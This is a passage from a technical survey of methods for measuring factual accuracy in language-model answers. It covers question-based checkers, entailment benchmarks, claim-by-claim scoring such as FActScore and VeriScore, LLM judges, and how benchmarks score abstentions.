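Other checkers generate questions about a text. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, introduced QAGS. QAGS picks out names and noun phrases in a summary, and a model writes questions that those phrases answer. A second model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. For one rugby match report, the question of who scored their first try of the season produced "Kevin Sinfield" from the summary and "Joel Moon" from the article.

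QAGS compares each pair of answers with token F1 and averages the results, so its last step still measures word overlap. For WRONG YEAR, the question "When was Marie Curie born?" produces "7 November 1876" from the candidate and "7 November 1867" from the reference. These share two of three words and score 0.67. If two other questions are about the person and the place, both score 1.00 and the average is 0.89, almost the same as the ROUGE-L score of 0.90 for the whole sentence. The score would be lower if a question included the wrong year, because the source would then contain no answer. NEGATED could score 1.00 if the generated questions left out the word "not".

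Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, tested each step of this method separately. They found that the way of comparing answers made a large difference on labelled summaries:

| Comparison of the two answers | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 68.4% |
| Token F1 | 71.7% |
| None, only a check that the source can answer the question | 73.3% |
| Model trained on human ratings of answer pairs | 77.5% |

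Every version gave zero to questions that the source couldn't answer. Adding token F1 to this check made the result slightly worse than the check alone, probably because token F1 penalised correct answers that were worded differently. QAFactEval uses the trained model. Q², a similar checker for dialogue, uses an NLI model to compare the answers, so it also depends on entailment.

Generating and answering questions is slow. On the same hardware, Laban and colleagues could check about 430 documents a minute with SummaC but only 23 with QuestEval, a question-based method.

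### TRUE: a comparison with overlap and similarity scores

*TRUE* brought together 11 human-labelled datasets with about 105,000 pairs of texts, covering summaries, dialogue, fact verification and paraphrases. The table shows each method's average AUROC on nine of them, omitting the other two because SummaC's model had trained on related data.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| NLI model with 11 billion parameters | 0.815 |
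| SummaC, simple version | 0.814 |
| Q² | 0.807 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.714 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.692 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.665 |
| Token F1 | 0.638 |

Averaging the three best methods raised the AUROC to 0.860, which suggests that they make different mistakes.

The gap was much wider on some datasets. On FEVER, where people wrote true and false claims about Wikipedia text, the NLI model scored 0.932, while token F1 and ROUGE-L were at chance. But on BEGIN, a set of dialogue replies, BERTScore (0.879) and token F1 (0.864) both beat the NLI model (0.826). Supported replies in BEGIN shared far more words with the source than unsupported ones. Word overlap can therefore work well when a model either copies its source or departs from it completely.

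The comparison puts overlap scores at some disadvantage because it uses the source as the reference, and sources are often much longer than the answers. But overlap scores also did badly in a test with human-written reference summaries. Wang, Cho and Lewis compared scores with human judgements of consistency on 235 news summaries, and found correlations of 0.55 for QAGS, 0.30 for BLEU-1, 0.28 for BERTScore and 0.24 for ROUGE-L. On 239 shorter and more freely worded summaries, the correlation was only 0.17 for QAGS and 0.13 for the best overlap score. The human raters also agreed less about these summaries.

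*Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) describes *GO FIGURE*, a study that deliberately added errors to summaries. ROUGE, which measures word overlap, sometimes gave higher scores to summaries with more errors.

Some of the methods' apparent mistakes in *TRUE* were errors in the human labels. The researchers examined 80 examples that the three best methods had all got wrong and found that 35 had a wrong label, compared with 10 in a random sample of 100. The methods also missed subtle errors. According to one source text, "philately" is the English version of a French word coined by Georges Herpin, but all three methods accepted the claim that "philately" is itself a French word.

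### LLM-AggreFact: results from 2024 to 2026

Most of the texts in TRUE came from older systems or from people. Tang and colleagues built LLM-AggreFact to test checkers on the output of newer language models. It combined ten human-labelled datasets with 12,949 test claims, nearly all from language models and AI search engines. The researchers excluded datasets with deliberately inserted errors. A later version includes RAGTruth, whose 16,371 claims bring the total to 29,320. A checker's score is its balanced accuracy averaged across the datasets, so a small dataset counts as much as RAGTruth.

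*HalluGuard* (2025) gives results for a larger MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, tested their company's system, which asks several models about each part of a claim and combines their answers. They also list the best earlier results. The highest is from nimble-v4-max, a model built to answer typed questions with probabilities instead of text. The averages below cover only the original ten datasets, so that old and new systems can be compared.

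| Checker | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 66.5% |
| SummaC, simple version | 67.9% |
| AlignScore | 70.4% |
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt | 75.3% |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 76.8% |
| nimble-v4-max | 78.4% |
| GauntletScore | 78.7% |

The best checkers of November 2026 are about 3 points ahead of GPT-4's result from 2024. The difference between the top two is too small to matter, since the 95% confidence interval for GauntletScore on all 11 datasets is about two points wide. The small MiniCheck model came close to GPT-4 and cost $0.24 to run on the whole test, compared with $107 for GPT-4. Tang and colleagues didn't test any overlap or similarity scores, so the table doesn't show how well those would work on newer models' claims.

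The older checkers scored lower when they used a single cut-off for all datasets. The trained version of SummaC scored 71.3% with a cut-off fitted to each dataset, but 62.1% with a fixed one. MiniCheck lost only 0.4 points from the same change.

Progress was also uneven. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to specialists' questions, GPT-4 scored 59.2% and nimble-v4-max 60.4%, not far above guessing. Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles are hard to check because each "claim" is a whole summary of several sentences, and one unsupported detail makes the whole summary count as unsupported. The small model MiniCheck scored 69.9% on them and nimble-v4-max only 67.6%, while GauntletScore, which checks the parts of each summary separately, reached 76.5%. But only about 56 of the 558 summaries are unsupported, so a few verdicts can change the score noticeably.

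Specialised subjects can cause further errors. *FISCAL* (2025) reports that the larger MiniCheck correctly judged 69.2% of the claims in FinDVer and 58.6% in Fin-Fact, two financial test sets. Further training on synthetic financial examples raised these figures to 75.6% and 62.6%.

A checker with a balanced accuracy near 80% still makes many mistakes. Hobbs and Hinson used two commercial models that each accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. If 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, a checker with these rates catches 67 of them and wrongly flags 99 of the other 900. About 60% of its warnings are therefore false, and 33 unsupported claims pass.

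These error rates also matter when researchers use a checker to compare language models. Hobbs and Hinson cite the company Vectara's leaderboard of hallucination rates in summaries of supplied documents. In October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, while GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had 5.6%. A checker that wrongly flagged 11% of supported summaries would report a rate of 11% for a model that never made a mistake. It could reliably measure differences of this size only if its errors affected all models equally.

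### Wrong, incomplete and long sources

All these methods take the source as given, so even a perfect checker would accept WRONG YEAR if the source had the same misprint.

An incomplete source makes true statements look unsupported. XSum, one of the datasets that Wang, Cho and Lewis used, takes the first sentence of each news article as the reference summary and the rest as the source. The generated summaries often contained facts, such as people's first names, that were missing from the shortened articles. This made errors hard for both human raters and QAGS to identify, so the researchers added the first sentence back to each article.

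The choice of source can also invalidate human labels. Tang and colleagues left a well-known set of labelled biographies out of LLM-AggreFact because the annotators might have relied on different articles from the ones given to the checker. A claim supported by one article could be unsupported by the other.

Long sources are harder to check because most of the smaller checkers have to split them. MiniCheck processes about 500 words at a time, while the web pages in one of its test sets average nearly 1,700. The checker takes the highest score from any part, so each extra part adds another chance of a false match. If an NLI model wrongly finds support in 1% of unrelated sentences and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match in a 33-sentence article is 1 − 0.99³³, or 28%. Larger parts reduce the number of comparisons, but the model then has to find the relevant detail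 in more text. In *TRUE*, all three of the best methods were less accurate once sources were longer than about 200 tokens.

Splitting also separates facts that are needed together to check a claim. The statement that Curie received her first Nobel Prize at 36 follows from her birth date and the date of the prize. If those dates are in different parts of a biography, neither part entails the statement, and taking the highest score doesn't combine them. Checking the answer's claims one by one doesn't help, because this is already a single claim. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets don't require evidence from widely separated passages or different documents, so a high score on LLM-AggreFact doesn't show that a checker can handle such cases.

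Taking the highest score also ignores disagreement between sources. If one retrieved page gives Curie's birth year as 1867 and another gives 1876, the checker finds support for both SHORT and WRONG YEAR and accepts both.

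## How are an answer's claims checked one by one?

A checker such as MiniCheck needs a source text to compare with the answer. An answer that a model writes from memory comes without one, and a long answer can make dozens of statements that need different sources. Claim-by-claim methods deal with this in five steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into *atomic claims*, short statements that each carry one fact.
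2. It rewrites any claim that is unclear on its own, for example by replacing "she" with a name. This step is called *decontextualisation*.
3. A search for each claim returns passages from Wikipedia or the web.
4. An entailment model or a prompted language model decides whether the passages support the claim.
5. The program combines the verdicts into a score.

The simplest score is *factual precision*:

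precision = supported claims / all claims

For ADDED CLAIM, the steps give:

| Atomic claim | What a sound biography contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | The same place | Supported |
| Marie Curie was born on 7 November 1867. | The same date | Supported |
| Marie Curie won three Nobel Prizes. | Two prizes, in 1903 and 1911 | Unsupported |

Precision is 2/3, compared with a ROUGE-L score of 0.80, and the table also shows which statement is wrong. SHORT has a precision of 2/2 once the program has turned it into sentences. WRONG YEAR gets 1/2 and NEGATED gets 0/2. The correct answer now ranks first, so the AUROC is 1, compared with 0 for BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L.

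This assumes that neither the splitter nor the checker makes a mistake. The score also depends on how finely the splitter divides the answer. If it treats the day and the year as separate claims, the score for WRONG YEAR rises to 2/3.

### FActScore

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) applied this method to biographies, using English Wikipedia as the source. They checked individual claims instead of whole sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. A model's FActScore is its average precision over the questions it answers, so refusals don't count. The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether Wikipedia supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that Wikipedia doesn't contradict itself.

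To obtain true scores, the researchers had three systems write biographies of 183 people. Freelancers corrected a machine-generated list of each answer's claims, and others labelled each claim as supported, unsupported or irrelevant. There were between 26 and 41 claims per answer. Unsupported and irrelevant claims both lower the score. Two people labelling the same claims agreed on 88% to 96% of them, depending on the system. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the people most often mentioned in training data to 16% for the rarest, and all three systems made more errors later in their answers.

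Min and colleagues then built an automatic version and reported an error of less than 2%. That figure is the difference between a system's estimated and human-labelled averages, and no single checker achieved it for all three systems:

| Source of the verdicts | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| LLaMA 7B with retrieved passages, plus a test based on word probabilities | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
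| ChatGPT with retrieved passages | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |

Both checkers ranked the systems correctly. ChatGPT was better at judging single claims, but it mostly erred by accepting unsupported ones, which raised its average scores. On the first two systems, the LLaMA checker wrongly accepted some claims and wrongly rejected others, so its mistakes largely cancelled out. *FActScore* is still used, and *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version.

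### SAFE and a target number of facts

A model can get a perfect FActScore by saying very little. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that describes her exclusion from the line of succession. Its facts are right, but it leaves out how she returned to the succession and became queen.

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, adds a recall term to deal with such omissions. It splits the answer with a version of FActScore's prompt, rewrites vague references, drops claims that it considers irrelevant, and searches Google for the rest. With S supported claims, C claims in total and a target of K supported facts, the score is:

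P = S / C and R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

ADDED CLAIM has S = 2 and C = 3. It scores 0.80 with a target of two facts and 0.31 with a target of ten. The 0.80 happens to equal its ROUGE-L score.

While S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (C + K). As with ROUGE-L, which has a formula of the same form, adding claims raises the score whenever the share of true ones among them is more than half the current score. A model with a score of 0.60 can therefore raise it by adding claims even if only a third of them are true. Plain precision would fall if the new claims were less accurate than the old ones. The incentive to guess disappears once the answer contains K supported facts, because recall can't rise further.

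The target is also hard to choose. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) sets K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models tested, which was 26 for biographies. SHORT would then score 0.14 despite being entirely correct. Of the two versions of GPT-3.5 tested, one wrote about 9 sentences per answer and scored 43.5, while the other wrote about 16 and scored 56.0. The paper attributes the lower score to the shorter answers. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) objects that the right number of facts depends on the question and the level of detail it calls for, and that this number can't be inferred from how other models behave.

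### VeriScore

FActScore and SAFE check everything in an answer, including jokes, advice and opinions. In an example from Song and colleagues, a model compares betacyanin, a plant pigment, to a superhero cape. No search result will support the comparison, so it lowers the model's precision even though it misleads nobody.

VeriScore extracts only *verifiable claims*. Each must describe one event or state, with any details of time or place needed to identify it. The extraction model receives each sentence along with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns with what they refer to. VeriScore then searches Google for each claim and computes F1@K.

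Song and colleagues tested the splitting and the verdicts separately. To test the splitting, three people compared SAFE's and VeriScore's claims for 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements (93%). They objected to SAFE claims such as "3.2 is a number", and to four overlapping claims about a single museum. However, the researchers had left out SAFE's relevance filter to save time and money, and it might have removed some of these claims.

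People judged 320 claims against search results. All three annotators agreed on 82% of the 50 claims they all saw. The search results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3% and left 42% undecided. VeriScore counts both contradicted and undecided claims as unsupported, so a low score often means the search found no proof, rather than that the answer was false. Of the small open models the researchers trained as checkers, a version of Llama 3 did best, with an F1 of 0.84 against the human labels.

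*Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5 and sets K to the median number of supported claims instead of the median number of all claims.

### Faster and coarser checks

VeriScore is slow because it handles every sentence and claim separately. For a typical answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims, it makes 14 calls to split the text, 23 searches and 23 calls for verdicts, which takes about 100 seconds. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) searches with whole sentences from the answer, then gives all the results to a small model trained to split the answer into claims and check them in one pass. It is 6.6 times as fast, and its scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80 across answers and 0.94 across systems. VeriScore also supplied the training labels, so the small model can learn VeriScore's mistakes, and these correlations are not evidence of accuracy.

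VeriFastScore also changes the recall term to min(C / K, 1), which counts unsupported claims as well as supported ones. Suppose K is 3. An answer with just the correct birthplace and date has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, so it scores 0.80. Adding the false claim about three Nobel Prizes lowers precision to 2/3 but raises recall to 1, and the score is still 0.80. With VeriScore's formula, the score would fall to 0.67.

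*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, August 2026) avoids splitting sentences where it can. A model lists which entities each sentence connects, and the method treats these connections as a graph. If the graph is compact and connected, the checker judges the sentence as a whole. Otherwise, it checks each connection separately, using the full sentence as context, and runs another search on any that remain uncertain.

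One study compared five methods on human-labelled answers. FastFact, one of the five, uses fewer searches by relying on the checking model's own knowledge where possible. VeriFastScore used its own trained model, and the other four used GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | Claims or sentences checked per answer | Searches per answer | Share of sentences with a verdict | Balanced accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
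| SAFE | 94 | 94 | 96.4% | 53.5% |
| VeriFastScore | 28 | 20 | 87.9% | 58.4% |
| FastFact | 17 | 5 | 44.1% | 59.1% |
| VeriScore | 34 | 34 | 73.5% | 64.5% |
| ElementCheck | 18 | 21 | 80.9% | 64.8% |

The workload figures come from one test set, where answers averaged 465 words, and the accuracy figures are averages over three test sets. SAFE did the most work, yet its accuracy was barely better than guessing. Scoring by sentence gives ElementCheck an advantage, because a program had to match the other methods' claims to sentences by embedding similarity before scoring them.

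On 2,468 sentences that ElementCheck, VeriScore and FastFact all judged, ElementCheck and VeriScore separated supported from unsupported sentences about equally well, at 73.8% and 74.4%. ElementCheck did better when the test also required separating refuted sentences from undecided ones, at 57.1% to VeriScore's 51.8%. Its clearest advantage over VeriScore is therefore that it needs fewer searches for similar accuracy.

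### Conditions and connections lost in splitting

Splitting an answer into claims works well when the text is simple. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misrepresented the answer, 13 were unclear on their own, and the model had missed three claims. The answers described people and topics in science and geography, where most sentences list facts.

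Explanations and arguments are harder to split into separate claims. For example, the sentence "Without the 1911 award, Marie Curie would have won only one Nobel Prize" is true, but a splitter that drops the condition produces the false claim that she won only one. The checker then penalises a correct answer.

A splitter can also drop the connection that is a sentence's main point. Song and colleagues discuss the statement that winning a 1968 championship solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A search might confirm that he won and that he had this reputation without confirming that the win solidified it. Keeping the connection makes the claim longer and harder to verify. Claims from explanatory answers averaged 12 words in their sample, compared with 7 for claims from biographies in *FActScore*.

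ElementCheck keeps sentences whole, which preserves the conditions and connections within each one. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) keeps the splitting step but aims to produce claims that suit the specific checker used to evaluate them. Neither approach covers connections between sentences.

### True claims that mislead together

Consider the question "Why did the French Academy of Sciences turn Marie Curie down?" and this answer:

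"In 1911, French newspapers reported an affair between Marie Curie and the physicist Paul Langevin. The French Academy of Sciences rejected her candidacy that year."

Both sentences are true, so precision is 2/2, and with a target of two facts F1@K is also 1. But a reader will conclude that the scandal cost her the seat, even though the Academy voted in January and the newspapers didn't run the story until November. The answer never states this false conclusion, so a splitter can't extract it for checking.

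Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested this weakness on 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. They used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each summary with the same events in a different order. In one example, the new order suggests that a woman's outing with another man provoked her partner's violence, although the violence came first. FActScore had an AUROC of 0.505 at telling accurate summaries from reordered ones, which is no better than chance. AlignScore reached 0.566, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.642 when given the whole source and summary. Zheng and colleagues' method, DoveScore, also checks the order of events and did over 8% better than the other methods that split the text. DoveScore could catch the Curie answer if the source gave the months.

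An answer can also combine true claims about different people. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a biography that gives Dick Hanley the birth year of a swimmer (1936) and the death year of an American football figure with the same name (1970). Wikipedia supports each claim, so the biography has a FActScore of 100%, although no such person existed.

Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia, and gave models passages that could come from more than one of those people's pages. Their metric, D-FActScore, groups all the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, finds the best-matching Wikipedia page, and checks the whole group against that page alone. This method lowered the score of one biography that merged three men named John Hemming from 100% to 71%. Human annotators found that scores fell by 8% to 16%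 for two of the three models they examined.

Splitting an answer into single claims makes it easier to detect false relations between real things. "Pierre Curie was born in Warsaw and Marie Curie in Paris" uses only names from their biographies, so a program that only looked for those names would accept it. Splitting the sentence gives two claims, each pairing a person with the wrong city, and a source that lists their birthplaces contradicts both.

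Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, label names, dates and citations instead of claims, reasoning that false claims usually contain an invented or misused entity. Because entities are exact stretches of the original text, the labels can train a detector that reads a model's internal state and flags errors as the model writes. Claude 4 Sonnet produced the labels using web search. Its labels matched a person's in 84% of 50 cases. In a test with planted errors, it caught 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Each label applies to a single entity, so the method has no step for comparing the two dates in the Hanley biography.

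### Missing, misleading and outdated evidence

A search can miss the evidence for a true claim. Song and colleagues looked into the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No search result mentioned the period and stuffed tigers together, so the checker labeled the claim unsupported. The researchers also searched extensively and found no evidence for or against it.

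*Beyond Precision* reports some of the lowest scores in this literature, probably for a similar reason. Jafari and colleagues tested six models on biographies of the 183 people from *FActScore* and measured a precision of only 6% to 14%, whereas people had given the much older InstructGPT 42.5%. Their method retrieves documents once for each question instead of once for each claim, so it may have missed the evidence for many true details. Most of the failed claims were unsupported rather than contradicted.

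Retrieving more text doesn't necessarily help a checker catch unsupported sentences. In tests of *ElementCheck* without a second search, GPT-4o-mini caught 16.1% of them when it read the top ten search snippets, 10.9% with twenty snippets, and 8.9% with passages from full web pages. Wang and colleagues suggest that irrelevant material in the extra text interfered with the verdicts. With a second, targeted search, the checker caught 52.0% of the unsupported sentences, but the share of supported sentences it accepted fell from 94.5% to 88.9%.

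As with exact match, such errors shrink the measured gap between models. A true gap of 40 points would appear as about 4 points with ten snippets and about 16 with the second search.

Evidence also goes out of date. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, collected 1,913 claims from models' answers to 85 questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Answers to 46% of the questions could change over time, for example with a new regulation or company policy. Each claim's label therefore includes the date for which it holds, and a checker can receive that date along with the claim.

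Niwa and colleagues also limited the evidence in advance to 1,397 web domains, including those of government bodies and newspapers. They excluded two fact-checking sites that might have revealed the verdict. Annotators had an average of more than nine candidate pages per claim but still couldn't decide 29% of the claims. When models had to choose the right source themselves instead of reading a supplied passage, the gap between the best and worst models tripled.

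### Padding and the facts that matter

Plain precision gives a trivial fact the same weight as the answer to the question. WRONG YEAR has a precision of 1/2. If the model adds eight true statements about Curie's career, precision rises to 9/10, although the birth date is still wrong. A recall target also rewards this padding. With K set to 10, the padded answer scores 0.90 on F1@K, while SHORT scores 0.33.

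Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, measured how much a key fact affects the score. They had GPT-4o write paragraph-length answers to 6,733 questions, then make two altered versions of each, one with the most important fact removed and one with it falsified. Another prompt labelled claims as vital, okay or less important. For recall, the model also listed the facts in the source documents and marked which of them an answer had to contain. These are the results for questions with a single answer, such as how many planets the solar system has:

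| Score | Original | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Precision on vital claims | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Recall of vital facts | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Answers with any unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |

FActScore barely changed when the key fact answering the question was removed. Precision on vital claims fell sharply when that fact was false, but only recall detected its removal, because a missing fact leaves no claim for precision to check.

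The strictest rule, which fails an answer with any unsupported vital claim, caught 89.5% of the falsified answers but also rejected 45.0% of the originals. Some of those rejections may be justified, since nobody had confirmed that the originals were correct. Some of the falsified answers also contradicted themselves. In one, the model changed Geronimo's tribe from Apache to Sioux but left a later mention of the Chiricahua Apache in the same sentence.

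Importance labels helped less with open-ended requests such as "Tell me about George Washington". Falsifying a fact in these answers lowered precision on vital claims from 82.7% to only 75.4%. A biography has no single key fact, and the model labelled 39% of the claims in biographies as vital, compared with 19% for questions with one answer.

Weights are a less drastic alternative to discarding the minor claims. *MAD-Fact* (2025) gives each claim a weight based on a reference set of facts and computes:

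weighted precision = total weight of true claims / total weight of all claims

If the birthplace and date each have a weight of 4 and the eight additions each have a weight of 1, the padded version of WRONG YEAR scores 12/16, or 0.75. That is lower than the unweighted 0.90 but still higher than the 0.50 it scored without padding, so the weights reduce the benefit of padding without removing it.

Jafari and colleagues apply weights to recall. They extract facts from documents retrieved for the question, and a language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for centrality to the topic. Each fact's weight combines the two ratings, and recall becomes:

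weighted recall = total weight of facts the answer covers / total weight of all reference facts

This replaces SAFE's arbitrary number with a list of facts that an answer should contain, so adding true but irrelevant facts no longer raises recall. However, the quality of the list depends on the retrieved documents, and an answer can lose points for omitting a detail that the reader didn't want.

Niwa and colleagues had people judge how important each claim was instead. They found that 25% of the claims directly answered the question and 65% were supplementary. All six language models they tested as checkers were less accurate on the direct answers than on the supplementary claims. An average over all claims therefore overstates a checker's accuracy on the direct answers, which readers most need to be right.

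### Cost per answer

Human checking cost about $4 per biography in *FActScore*. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim, or roughly $84 for an average answer of 11 claims. Three professionals judged each claim from scratch and searched web pages for evidence, whereas *FActScore*'s annotators could rely on Wikipedia.

Automatic checking is cheaper, but still expensive for researchers who may want to check thousands of answers. Song and colleagues spent $1,038 scoring 400 answers with VeriScore and OpenAI's models, or about $2.60 each at 2024 prices. Their own trained models avoid that fee, but took about four hours on one graphics processor just to extract the claims from 400 answers.

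Token counts stay useful for longer than prices. In the *ElementCheck* comparison, SAFE used about 59,000 tokens and 125 model calls per answer, VeriScore about 31,000 and 45, and ElementCheck about 25,000 and 26.

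## How reliable is a language model as the grader?

Claim-by-claim checking can take dozens of model calls for one answer. When a question has a short, known answer, one call may be enough. An *LLM judge* is a language model that follows marking instructions in a prompt and grades another model's answer. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, used one for SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 questions that each have a single indisputable answer. The judge, a version of ChatGPT, receives the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, and returns one of three grades:

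- *Correct*: the candidate contains the whole reference answer and doesn't contradict it.
- *Incorrect*: the candidate contradicts the reference, even if it hedges.
- *Not attempted*: the candidate doesn't give the whole reference answer, but doesn't contradict it either.

By these definitions, SHORT is correct, WRONG YEAR and NEGATED are incorrect, and "I don't know" is not attempted.

### What a judge can use

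A judge receives the question, so it can identify which differences from the reference matter. *Beyond BLEU* (Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from botany. The question asks about the base of a plant's leaves, and the reference describes the base as wedge-shaped but also describes the tip. A model answered, "The base of the leaves is wedge-shaped", and an expert gave it full marks for accuracy and completeness. The answer scored only 0.47 on ROUGE-L and 0.84 on BERTScore, compared with averages of 0.77 and 0.93 for the 100 answers in the study.

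The SimpleQA prompt has a rule that if the reference contains more than the question asks for, the candidate needs only the part that answers the question. Other rules allow the candidate to omit details that the reader can infer, such as "California" in "San Francisco, California", and to misspell a name if it is clearly the same name.

A judge may also accept aliases that the reference leaves out. For this reason, *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) kept only one reference for each NQ-Open question and relied on the judge to accept equivalent answers. This works for different wordings of one answer, but it's riskier when a question has two correct answers, such as Isaac Newton's birth date in the old and new calendars, because the judge may reject the one that the reference omits.

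### One answer, four marking rules

The grade for ADDED CLAIM, which gives Curie's birthplace and date correctly but credits her with three Nobel Prizes, depends on the grading prompt. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) revised the questions and grading prompt of SimpleQA. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) and *Cortex* (2026) use shorter prompts with the same three grades.

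| Prompt | Rule on additions | Grade for ADDED CLAIM |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | The definition forbids only contradictions of the reference, but a note on hedging also forbids incorrect information | Unclear |
| SimpleQA Verified | Ignore anything beyond the reference unless it contradicts the reference | Correct |
| *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* | Accept an answer that matches, implies or covers the reference, and ignore explanations | Correct |
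| *Cortex* | Reject an answer that adds a false claim | Incorrect |

The strictest rule is also the hardest to apply, because the reference doesn't mention prizes and the judge has to rely on its training for the fact that Curie won two. *Cortex* also counts an incomplete answer as incorrect, whereas the SimpleQA definitions would usually make it "not attempted". Two papers can therefore report SimpleQA results but count the same answers differently.

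### Judging without a reference

Some judges grade without a reference answer. *The Future of Facts* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a model only a question and an answer, and the model judges whether the answer is correct. In another version, the model judges whether the answer is incorrect, which can expose a model that tends to reply "True" whatever the question. A separate prompt has the model compare answers with a known correct one.

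Without a reference, the judge must rely on its own knowledge, so it may accept an error it would have made itself. Gharsallah and colleagues describe three tests of such judges. In JudgeBench, where the judge must pick the objectively better of two responses to a difficult problem, GPT-4o did only slightly better than chance. FBI contains 2,400 answers altered to make them worse. Judges missed the drop in quality in more than half of them on average, though they did better with a reference. In FELM, GPT-4 was far from reliable at finding factual errors. Giving the judge retrieved evidence consistently helped in FELM, but asking it to reason step by step helped only the stronger models.

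A judge can also grade by *rubric*, a written description of what earns each score. Gharsallah and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 5 and supplied the reference as an example of a 5. An answer earns 3 if it is "mostly factually correct" but has some inaccuracies, and 2 if it has untrue statements that affect its quality. WRONG YEAR could fit either description. A rubric allows finer distinctions than three grades, but makes it easier for judges to disagree.

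### How benchmarks score "I don't know"

After grading, a benchmark has to decide how an unanswered question affects the score. SimpleQA combines two percentages, the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly, into an F-score. With c correct answers, i incorrect ones and n questions not attempted:

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

A guess raises the F-score on average if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. The same is true of SAFE's F1@K, which has a formula of the same form. Wei and colleagues point out that guessing always raises the expected score when the model is at least 50% sure, but the threshold is usually much lower. If a model has an F-score of 0.40, any guess with more than a 20% chance of being right raises its score on average.

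As an alternative, Wei and colleagues suggest giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for no answer and −p for an incorrect one. A guess then raises the expected score only when its chance of being right is above p / (1 + p), which is 50% for p = 1 and 90% for p = 9. Results that Haas and colleagues published in 2025 for two older models show how much the choice of scoring rule matters. The last row is calculated from the others, with p = 1.

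| Measure on SimpleQA Verified | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted | 97.0% | 35.5% |
| Correct, of all questions | 34.4% | 19.2% |
| Correct, of those attempted | 35.5% | 54.1% |
| F-score | 34.9 | 28.3 |
| Correct minus incorrect | −28.2 | 2.9 |

GPT-4o answered more questions correctly but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. It leads on the F-score but trails on the measure that penalises errors. According to *Thomson* (2026), abstaining lowers a model's F-score but does not ruin it.

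A newer benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), doesn't penalize abstention. It contains 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Scores run from −100 to 100, with 0 meaning equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. In the October 2026 version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. These results don't include the models released in November.

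Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and would have ranked ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon on accuracy alone. If the score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it answered about 59% correctly and about 5% incorrectly.

Definitions of "hallucination rate" also differ. Artificial Analysis divides the incorrect answers by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. *S³* (2026), which grades SimpleQA by string matching instead of a judge, divides them by the questions that the model answered. One model in that paper gave 3,384 incorrect answers and skipped 116 questions, while a modified version gave 2,969 incorrect answers and skipped 675. The original looks slightly better under the paper's definition, with a rate of 80.4% against 81.3%.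 The modified version looks much better under the Artificial Analysis definition, with a rate of 81.5% against 96.7%.

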